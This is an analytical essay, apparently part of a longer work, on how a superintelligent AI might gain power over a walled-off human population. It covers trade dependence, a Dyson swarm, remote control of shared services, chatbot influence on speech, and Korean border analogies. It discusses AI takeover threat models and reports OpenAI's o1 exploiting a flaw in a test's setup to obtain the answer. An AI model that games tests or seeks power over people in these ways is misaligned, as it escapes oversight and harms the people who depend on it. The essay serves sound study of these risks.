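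A superintelligence could undersell people in far more trades than China did. The islanders might gain on average and still lose their boatyards, clinics and workshops within a few years. Those closures would also increase the AI's power, because k depends partly on whether anyone on the island still provides an alternative. The table above doesn't show k changing over time, but ten years of cheap imports could move the island down several rows.

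### Sunlight

Unlike the island's river, the Sun is outside everyone's territory, 150 million km away, and no human-only zone could survive as it is without sunlight.

Earth receives very little of what the Sun gives off. The share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit. With R as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, that is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

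or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that wanted more energy could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. If they orbited as close in as Mercury does, they would never come within 90 million km of Earth, yet a complete swarm would leave the planet in darkness. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in Six Hours*, estimated that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart for material in about 31 years. Because the number of machines would keep doubling, people might notice almost no dimming until the last few years.

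Some optimists argue, as in the separation equilibrium, that space is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. To spare Earth's sunlight, the AI would have to give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. An AI with no concern for people would likewise take Earth's sunlight, because it could do slightly more with it.

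The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want every last bit of energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to solve ever harder problems, which rewards persistence. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This shows that training can produce unexpected persistence on a set task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, though only one powerful AI would have to want it.

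In the best-known reply, Paul Christiano suggests that an AI might care about people very slightly. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, a billionth of its concern could be enough. Wei Dai answers that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty or a taste for power, and people might not like the life it left them with. Others object to the comparison with Arnault because people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking a stranger for a gift. That would matter to a human billionaire, but it gives an indifferent AI no extra reason to agree. Others suggest that the AI might treat people well in case an even stronger mind later judged it by its conduct, though nobody knows how likely an AI would be to reason that way.

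Christiano's reply depends on an AI giving up very little sunlight to spare Earth, but it would have to give up more than the figure of $77 suggests. The collectors and Earth would move along different orbits, so a single small hole in the swarm would not stay in line with the planet. A simple rule would be to keep a whole band clear along the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the band would cover a fraction of the sphere equal to Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun. That is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, or some 94,000 times the share that Earth receives.

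However, the Sun is much wider than Earth, and light from its whole face reaches us. At Mercury's distance, the light heading for Earth is still about 860,000 km across, and a band wide enough to let all of it through covers 0.7% of the sphere. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice, so the collectors could not stay out of the band and would have to turn edge-on as they passed through it. The table converts each arrangement into the same share of Arnault's fortune.

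| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Collectors turn edge-on only while they are between Earth and the Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A clear band, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.3 million |
| A clear band for the Sun's whole face | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

An AI could recover some of this sunlight by placing more collectors beyond Earth's orbit, so the larger losses apply to a simple design. They are still small fractions of the total, but an AI that cared enough to give up only a billionth of it would not accept them. The arrangement in the second row loses less, but it needs precise steering for as long as the swarm exists. If the AI stopped maintaining the steering, Earth would go dark.

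Even a perfect gap in the swarm would not be enough to protect Earth, because the collectors would eventually give off the energy they used as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. With no gap, the planet would be dark but not frozen, and plants would die because they can't grow on infrared. With a gap, Earth would get both the sunlight and the heat, which would warm it by around 50°C. An agreement to protect sunlight would therefore also have to cover where the swarm sends its heat.

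### Whether trade gives an AI a reason for peace

Trade can give the AI power over the islanders, but it could also protect them if the AI gains more by trading with them than by attacking them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) make this case through law. At present, an AI can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its developers may switch it off or retrain it. This gives an AI with its own goals little to lose by attacking, and creates the kind of mutual fear that withdrawal is meant to ease. They propose giving such AIs the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then expect a long series of profitable exchanges, which a fight would end. The proposal is most convincing for AIs roughly as powerful as people, which would risk losing a fight and would need people's help with many things.

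*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that is much stronger than people, cares nothing for them, and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI can trade for the zinc or steal it. In the mildest case, people can punish theft, and will if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. The AI expects this, so it trades.

Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it pays to take only part of their zinc so that they stay. If they can't leave either, the AI still has an interest in what they will produce next year, so it taxes them as a far-sighted dictator would. Let S be what it gains by taking everything now, T what it gains each year from a tax, and r what it gets in each later year after taking everything, when people have little reason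 to work. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much it values next year compared with this year. It prefers the tax if

δ(S − r) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 30 and r = 10, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a condition easily, because a machine with backups can expect to survive for a very long time.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, people can respond by producing just enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is short-sighted.

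The model omits the possibility that the AI could replace the people. If it seizes the mines and its own machines then produce 40 a year (r = 40), the condition requires δ to be at least 70/60, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. Whenever r exceeds T, no amount of patience protects people, and a patient AI has the most to gain from removing them.

Thompson gives a reason to think r would stay low. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave mining to them, because it could earn more by using its computing for something else. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and MIRI illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's time falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45, even though Freedonia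 is faster at making both.

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic leaves out the resources needed to keep the workers alive. Sylvanians need food, land and light, and Freedonia might produce more by using those itself. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but many were no longer worth their feed. He adds that Europeans often gained more by taking Native American land than they would have by trading with the people who lived on it. The trade argument therefore holds only while people produce more of what the AI wants than its machines could produce from the same resources. That may well be true of early AIs, which will need human technicians and power stations, but it seems unlikely for a superintelligence with mature robots.

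An AI that needs nothing from people would have no reason to rob them, but it could still harm them through pollution or by taking the sunlight. Thompson briefly suggests that people could pay it to stop. That would be hard, because they would have nothing it needs.

A stronger party that does value trade may restrain itself. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country can gain by committing not to use all its power, because customers who feel safe won't build alternatives. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the international institutions that the United States built after 1945 as such commitments. It also observes that the current Trump administration seems to think these institutions do too little for American interests. A stronger party that restrains itself for its own gain can stop when it reconsiders that gain.

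The islanders might worry that reducing their dependence would make conflict more likely. According to Mayer, countries that trade less with each other also lose less by fighting. He concluded from work with colleagues on American tariffs against China that cutting trade does more harm than good when relations start out peaceful, but the reverse when conflict is already likely. But trade restrains each side through what that side would lose, and the AI might lose almost nothing if it stopped trading with an island of a million people. In that case, the islanders would give up very little protection by reopening their own power station.

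## AI services and infrastructure run from outside

Even if the islanders reopened their power station, they would still share other technical systems with the AI. People already rely on satellites, security software and email that companies run from another continent. Several of these services have failed or stopped, which shows how much an operator can do from far away.

The operator of a shared system can stop the service for everyone or for chosen users. It can change the service, usually by sending new software that users' machines install automatically. It can also see some of what passes through, either the content itself or only records of who used the system and when. The AI running the island's power cable could cut the current, alter the software that balances the grid, or tell from the meters which houses are empty.

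### Stopping a service: Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, since soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022. By 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals. SpaceX can switch their coverage on or off area by area.

In July 2025, Reuters reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. It cited three people familiar with the order. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

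In another, less disputed decision from 2022, Musk refused to switch on Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine wanted the coverage for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned off existing coverage, then corrected himself. The refusal left the drones without a connection, but whether that counts as influence depends on whether it is compared with the existing lack of coverage or with the coverage Ukraine requested.

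On 24 July 2025, the day before the Reuters report, Starlink failed almost everywhere for about two and a half hours. The service had more than 6 million users in about 140 countries. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs the core of the network. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the connection dropped along the whole front and some missions went ahead without video. The accident would have looked much like a deliberate cut to soldiers who lost their connection.

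The clearest case came in February 2026, because SpaceX openly acknowledged it. Russian forces had been using smuggled terminals, some of them mounted on attack drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry set up a list of approved terminals, and unlisted ones in Ukraine stopped working. This let SpaceX cut off Russian forces without sending anyone there, while Ukrainian forces on the same battlefield stayed connected. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Ukrainian counterattacks that month likely took advantage of the disruption.

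### Changing a service: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The software regularly downloads new instructions so that it can recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that required 21 inputs. The program supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed the computer.

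CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike, which blames Delta's systems for the slow recovery. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found signs of network disruption at 759 American hospitals that day. CrowdStrike rejects the study because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software.

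Nobody has suggested that CrowdStrike meant to do this. Its customers had good reason to accept automatic updates, since a computer that waits a week for an update is open to a week of new attacks. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. An island could ask for the same terms and test each update at one clinic before the rest install it. This would catch an update that crashes computers, but it would be much less useful against a change whose effects appear slowly or one that only a superintelligence understands well.

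### Seeing what passes through: Microsoft and its customers

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both statements can be true if the court itself closed the account under pressure from the sanctions, but neither Microsoft nor the court has fully explained in public what happened. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

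The dispute is about withdrawal of service, and nobody has shown that Microsoft read Khan's messages. But an email provider generally holds its customers' messages as well as controlling access to them, and a 2018 US law can require American companies to hand over data they control, including data stored abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had not happened.

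A second Microsoft case shows how much an operator can learn about a customer without reading the customer's content. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's services. It said it had not looked at the unit's content and had relied on its own business records, including how much storage the unit used. Similarly, an AI running the island's data link could learn a lot from which households called the clinic, even if it couldn't hear the calls.

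### Is an AI supplier a security risk?

American courts have spent much of 2026 considering how far these powers extend to an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

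Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the designation violated the law it was based on, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

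Her ruling examines the three powers in some detail. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It also cannot see what users type. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The two prohibitions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. By the end of the case, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

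The government won the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

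The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. One set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. The court also found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation abroad, and said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

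The appeals majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version. The Pentagon could not be expected to keep using systems "trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny. The law in this second case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that it applies even without a bad motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

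Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that includes sabotage, means deliberate and deceptive subversion and does not cover a company that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the government could now use the law to coerce suppliers. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

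The government's supporters think the uncertainty itself is the danger. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that armed forces can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised the model's unpredictability as a separate concern, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would.

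The majority's view seems right as a description of influence. A supplier's training affects what users can do with a model, whatever the supplier's motives, and the effect continues after the supplier delivers the model. But the same could be true of any company's model, so this does not by itself show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. Judge Lin's findings are better evidence on that question because she examined what Anthropic could do to a model already in use.

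The Pentagon's arrangement also suggests that the islanders could run a copy of the AI's software on their own computers. The AI could then no longer stop the service remotely or read their questions. It could influence them through the service only by what it had built into the copy and what it put into later versions. The islanders could refuse those versions, but their system would become increasingly outdated. However, a capable copy running on the island might count as the AI's presence there, which the 200 km rule forbids. The islanders would also have to trust tests that they had designed themselves, rather than tests designed by a superintelligence.

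### Borrowed words

An AI service that works as its operator intends may still change its users in ways nobody chose. The best evidence so far concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" far more than people did, and researchers have looked for those words in human language.

Writing is weak evidence of a change in people's own habits, since anyone can paste in a chatbot's text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI had become more common in news articles, while comparable words had not. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found a similar change in punctuation across nearly 150,000 press releases from members of the US Congress. Staff might have used chatbots to write them, but according to the paper, new staff or a new political climate could also have changed the style.

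Unscripted speech is more informative. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words of transcripts from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could be due to chance. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" became rarer. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that the overused words were already becoming more popular, and Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open.

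Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, came closer to identifying the cause. The latest version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, which they screened for spontaneous speech. To estimate how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT, they used a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT did not favour and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

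Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than in this comparison, with a margin from 22% to 63%. The share was about 30% higher in education and business podcasts, though the rise in education could have been chance. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such jump when they applied the same test to earlier dates, so the timing fits ChatGPT better than a trend that had already begun. They can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the comparison words.

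They then tested the cause directly in an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

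The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. By the earlier definition, its choice of synonym had an influence of at least 0.35 on what a person said a few minutes later. That is larger than most effects in the persuasion trials, but "mug" and "cup" mean much the same, so people had no reason to resist. Yakura and colleagues note that people pick up words from one another to a similar degree. The experiment does not show whether the effect lasted into the following week, nor do the podcasts show whether speakers also adopted ChatGPT's opinions.

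The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell below the level in the comparison. By then people had begun to mock the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Either could explain the fall. If ridicule was the reason, people can stop following an influence once they recognise it, but if it was the newer models, OpenAI changed how people talk twice, apparently without intending to the first time. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

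The effects would probably be stronger on an island with one AI. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a speaker connected to much of the population spread a preferred word much further than an equally stubborn speaker placed at random. The word also reached people who had never met the well-connected speaker. Islanders who refused to use the data link could still pick up the AI's vocabulary from their neighbours.

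### Persuasive language that nobody requested

Chatbots also use persuasion techniques when nobody has told them to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) took 40 requests for information or advice from Reddit, on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. They turned these into 6,000 simulated conversations with five models from different companies. A language model played the user, in 15 styles that ranged from factual questions to emotional venting. The chatbot had instructions to be persuasive in half the conversations and only minimal instructions in the rest.

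The researchers compared labels from one of the five chatbots, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of human experts, then had it label all the replies, including its own. The chatbots had not been told to persuade anyone, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The chatbots mostly appealed to logic, in 69% of their replies, while people relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. In conversations about mental health, the chatbots' most common technique was encouragement.

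These figures are less alarming than they sound. The list of 40 techniques includes giving reasons, evidence and kind words, so a chatbot could hardly give useful advice without using one. A long reply also has more room for a technique than a short comment does. No real person took part in the simulated conversations, so the audit can't show that anyone changed their mind. In the donation experiment described earlier, which did measure behaviour, ordinary advice from a chatbot had no detectable effect on how much people gave.

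In the half of the audit where the researchers told the models to persuade, the share of replies that encouraged users to think a question through fell from about 21% to under 4%, and selective framing became much more common. The models' ordinary advice was therefore noticeably different from deliberate persuasion. Alibaba's Qwen3 offered more affirmation and positive emotion, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered more logic and evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute this difference to the developers' training choices. An islander who asks an AI for help with depression would get the style its training had produced and, with no other AI to talk to, might think it was the only way to answer.

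### Use and dependence

More than a billion people now use AI. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening could go back to a cookbook. But the CrowdStrike failure crashed less than 1% of Windows computers and still grounded thousands of flights, because the airlines had no quick replacement for those machines. To estimate dependence, researchers need to know what else people could use, how long switching would take, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work without the service.

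The American government's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much the time needed to stop using an AI product varies among its users. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, but the Pentagon gave its own departments up to 180 days. Bureaucracy probably accounts for some of that delay, but the Pentagon had also built Claude into classified systems and its contractors' work.

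The government could order an immediate halt largely because all of these agencies could turn to another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. But some officials did not know in advance what they would lose. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its staff to find out which of their work depended on Claude and what they could use instead.

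## Separated peoples: the Korean border and no-contact territories

The users of Starlink, CrowdStrike and Claude had mostly chosen to connect. In a few places, governments have tried to keep two populations apart with soldiers, patrols and criminal law. The Korean border divides two hostile states with large armies. In the Andaman Islands and the Amazon, states keep outsiders away from small, much weaker groups that live without regular contact with anyone else. These barriers have kept most people on their own side for decades, but much has still crossed them.

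### Loudspeakers and balloons

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War without a peace treaty. It drew a Military Demarcation Line across the peninsula, and each army withdrew 2 km from it, leaving a strip 4 km wide and about 250 km long. Neither side may commit hostile acts in the strip, and nobody may cross the line without permission from a joint military commission. Both sides later built armed guard posts there anyway, and South Korea found four tunnels under the line between 1974 and 1990, but neither army has invaded since the armistice.

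Sound crosses the strip easily, and both sides have aimed loudspeakers at each other since the early 1960s, with long breaks. In August 2015, after mines maimed two South Korean soldiers, the South resumed its broadcasts for the first time in eleven years. The armies exchanged fire, and after several days of talks the North expressed regret for the injuries and the South switched the loudspeakers off. North Korea's leaders clearly disliked the broadcasts, but that is weak evidence that their soldiers believed what they heard, since a government may object to an insult as strongly as to a threat. Researchers can't survey those soldiers, so they have no equivalent of the studies of foreign broadcasts in Croatia and East Germany.

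The most recent round began with balloons, which South Korean groups, many led by defectors from the North, have long used to float leaflets over the border. South Korea's parliament banned this in December 2020, with penalties of up to three years in prison, but the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in September 2023, according to JURIST's *South Korea court overturns North Korea leaflet ban* (2023). In May 2024 North Korea began sending balloons filled with rubbish, which it called retaliation. The South restarted its loudspeakers in response, and the North then blared noise at South Korean villages.

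South Korea's military had detected about 5,500 North Korean trash balloons by 23 September 2024, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean military vows 'stern' measures should N. Korea cross the line* (2024). *Database*, from the American research organisation CSIS, gives a figure of between 3,000 and 8,000 over five months and lists cigarette butts, batteries and human faeces among the contents. How many arrived depended on the wind. About 480 of some 500 balloons from a launch in July landed in the South, but only about 4% of more than 240 from a later launch did, according to Korea Daily's *North launches more than 240 trash-laden balloons overnight*. A sender who could forecast the wind better would have had more control over where the balloons landed.

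South Korea stopped its broadcasts in June 2025, and the North soon did the same. In August the South's military took down about 20 fixed loudspeaker systems, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026). In December parliament passed two laws that restrict balloon flights and let police stop leaflet launches. The Korea Times' *Nat'l Assembly passes bill allowing police to intervene in anti-NK leaflet launches* (2025) reports that the main opposition party said the police law infringed freedom of expression. The unification ministry said the laws had effectively ended the leaflet campaigns.

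These laws restrain South Koreans, but some have still sent things across the border. Three civilians flew drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026, and two of the drones crashed there (Asia News Network, *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*). In October 2026 a regulator fined a nonprofit because an employee had launched a balloon towards the North carrying the personal data of 131 defectors (Kim, 2026, *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea*). On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to 23 years in prison for ordering drones over Pyongyang while president (Park, 2026, *Seoul court reduces Yoon's jail sentence to 23 years*). An agreement with an AI would also have to deal with people on the human side, including officials, who want to send something across.

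The quiet on the border is fragile. On 21 October 2026 Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, announced that loudspeakers would start operating along the whole border within the month. She was objecting to the warning broadcasts and warning shots that South Korean soldiers use when Northern troops cross the line. *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'* (Bahk, 2026) reports that she counted 2,780 such broadcasts, so the South's effort to keep soldiers out of its territory had also sent a stream of messages across the border.

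A day later she said only that the loudspeakers would be on standby. *Kim Yo-jong Warned of Resuming Loudspeakers in October* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 29 October residents of the border city of Paju said they had heard broadcasts from the North, but South Korea's intelligence service called the reports false. *North Korean loudspeakers visible at border, but no broadcasts heard* (Betts and O'Carroll, 2026) reports that on 4 November loudspeakers were visible at two places but silent. The residents and their own government disagreed about whether loudspeakers had been used, even though a loudspeaker pointed at a town should be one of the easiest kinds of influence to detect.

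### The factories at Kaesong

From 2004 to 2016, South Korean companies ran factories at Kaesong, a few kilometres north of the demilitarized zone, with electricity from the South. By the end, around 120 companies employed about 54,000 North Koreans there. Managers crossed the border by road with both governments' permission.

Either government could stop work at the Kaesong Industrial Complex. In April 2013 North Korea withdrew its workers, and the factories stood idle for about five months. On 10 February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch, the South announced it was closing the complex. The next day the North expelled the remaining Southerners and froze the companies' property, and that night the South cut the power. The power cut also stopped a water-treatment plant that had supplied households in the city of Kaesong, who had no say in either government's decision.

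South Korea justified closing Kaesong partly by claiming that about 70% of the workers' wages had gone to the ruling party and its weapons programmes. The unification minister soon conceded that he had no firm evidence, and in 2017 a panel appointed by his ministry found no solid basis for the claim. Even after South Korean managers had worked at Kaesong for eleven years, their government could not establish where the money went.

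Some of the Kaesong complex's effects were unintended. Companies gave their workers Choco Pies, a chocolate-covered snack, as a bonus. Workers resold them, and the pies became popular in Northern markets. In 2014, the authorities pressed the companies to hand out other goods instead.

The North later used some of the factories without permission. In November 2024 South Korea's military reported that North Korean soldiers were cutting the power lines that had once supplied the complex. The lines had carried no power for years, so the North gave up only the chance of a future supply.

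### Water on the Imjin

The Imjin River flows from North Korea into the South. In early September 2009, the North released without warning about 40 million tonnes of water from the Hwanggang Dam, some 40 km above the border. The flood killed six South Koreans who were camping and fishing about 25 km below the border.

South Korean officials disagreed about whether the North had deliberately released the water from the Hwanggang Dam. NK Econ Watch's *The Hwanggang Dam incident* (2009), a collection of news reports from the time, quotes the unification minister as saying that the release appeared deliberate, though perhaps not an attack. A week later, the defence minister told parliament that there was no solid evidence of an attack and that the dam had been full, which was also the North's explanation. The speaker of South Korea's parliament proposed that lawmakers inspect the site, but the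 North did not immediately respond.

The South's failures contributed to the deaths. Its military had detected the rising water but did not tell the local government, and flood alarms along the river did not work. Working alarms might have saved the campers whatever the North's motive was.

On 14 October 2009 the North expressed regret for "unintended human casualties" and promised to give notice of future releases, according to Salon's *NKorea 'regrets' causing deadly flood in SKorea* (2009). The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to have released water from border dam* (2025) reports that it gave notice intermittently in 2010 and 2013 and has not done so since. There was no penalty for breaking the promise and, unlike under the Indus treaty, no court to rule on disputes.

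The North released water again in July 2026. On 21 July the river reached 10.1 metres at a bridge near the border, though heavy rain had also raised it, according to Financial News' *Flood warning for Imjingyo Bridge on the Imjin River upgraded* (2026). Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported the military's warning that the flood might have washed North Korean land mines downstream. The North had laid the mines to stop people from crossing.

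South Korea now monitors the dam by satellite, photographing the area three or four times a day, and continuously in an emergency. The water takes about six hours to reach the South, which officials consider enough time to prepare, according to The Korea Times' *Measures ready for N. Korea's unannounced dam water releases* (2026). This monitoring has made the broken promise much less dangerous. It works because the dam is visible from space and the water moves slowly, but the islanders would get no such warning before their power cable went dead.

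### Jamming and the guard posts

North Korea has also interfered with satellite navigation in the South. Ships and aircraft use faint signals from American GPS satellites, which stronger transmissions on the same frequencies can drown out. In the spring of 2012, sixteen days of jamming affected more than 1,000 aircraft and about 250 ships, by South Korea's count. The aircraft had other navigation instruments, and none crashed. During further jamming in 2016, about 70 fishing boats returned to port. Jamming resumed in late May 2024, as the first rubbish balloons arrived.

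Despite their disputes, the two armies have inspected each other once. Under a military agreement of 19 September 2018, each side chose eleven guard posts inside the zone, demolished ten and disarmed the eleventh, which it kept as a relic. On 12 December, eleven teams of seven from each side walked across the line to check the results, the South's in the morning and the North's in the afternoon. Five days later, South Korea's defence ministry announced that the North's posts could no longer serve any military purpose.

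The agreement lasted about five years. In November 2023 the North launched a spy satellite, the South suspended part of the agreement, and the North abandoned it. Within days, Northern soldiers were back at some of the demolished posts with heavy weapons. Critics in the South asked whether the underground parts had survived and whether the inspectors had been able to check them. In March 2025 South Korea's state auditor asked prosecutors to investigate former defence officials over the verification. The soldiers' quick return doesn't show whether the underground parts survived, because at first they put up temporary wooden posts, which need nothing underground. The inspectors had visited each site only once, so they could not say what happened there afterwards.

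The inspection was also narrow. North Korea had about 160 guard posts in the zone, so the Southern teams saw fewer than a tenth of them. The agreement gave them no right to examine the gates of the Hwanggang Dam or the jamming equipment. The inspectors had no role in checking loudspeakers or leaflets, which came under a separate declaration from April 2018, and neither side's teams examined trade or electricity. Even a perfect inspection of every guard post on both sides would not have made campers on the Imjin safer, because the North can release the water from far behind its own lines.

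### North Sentinel Island

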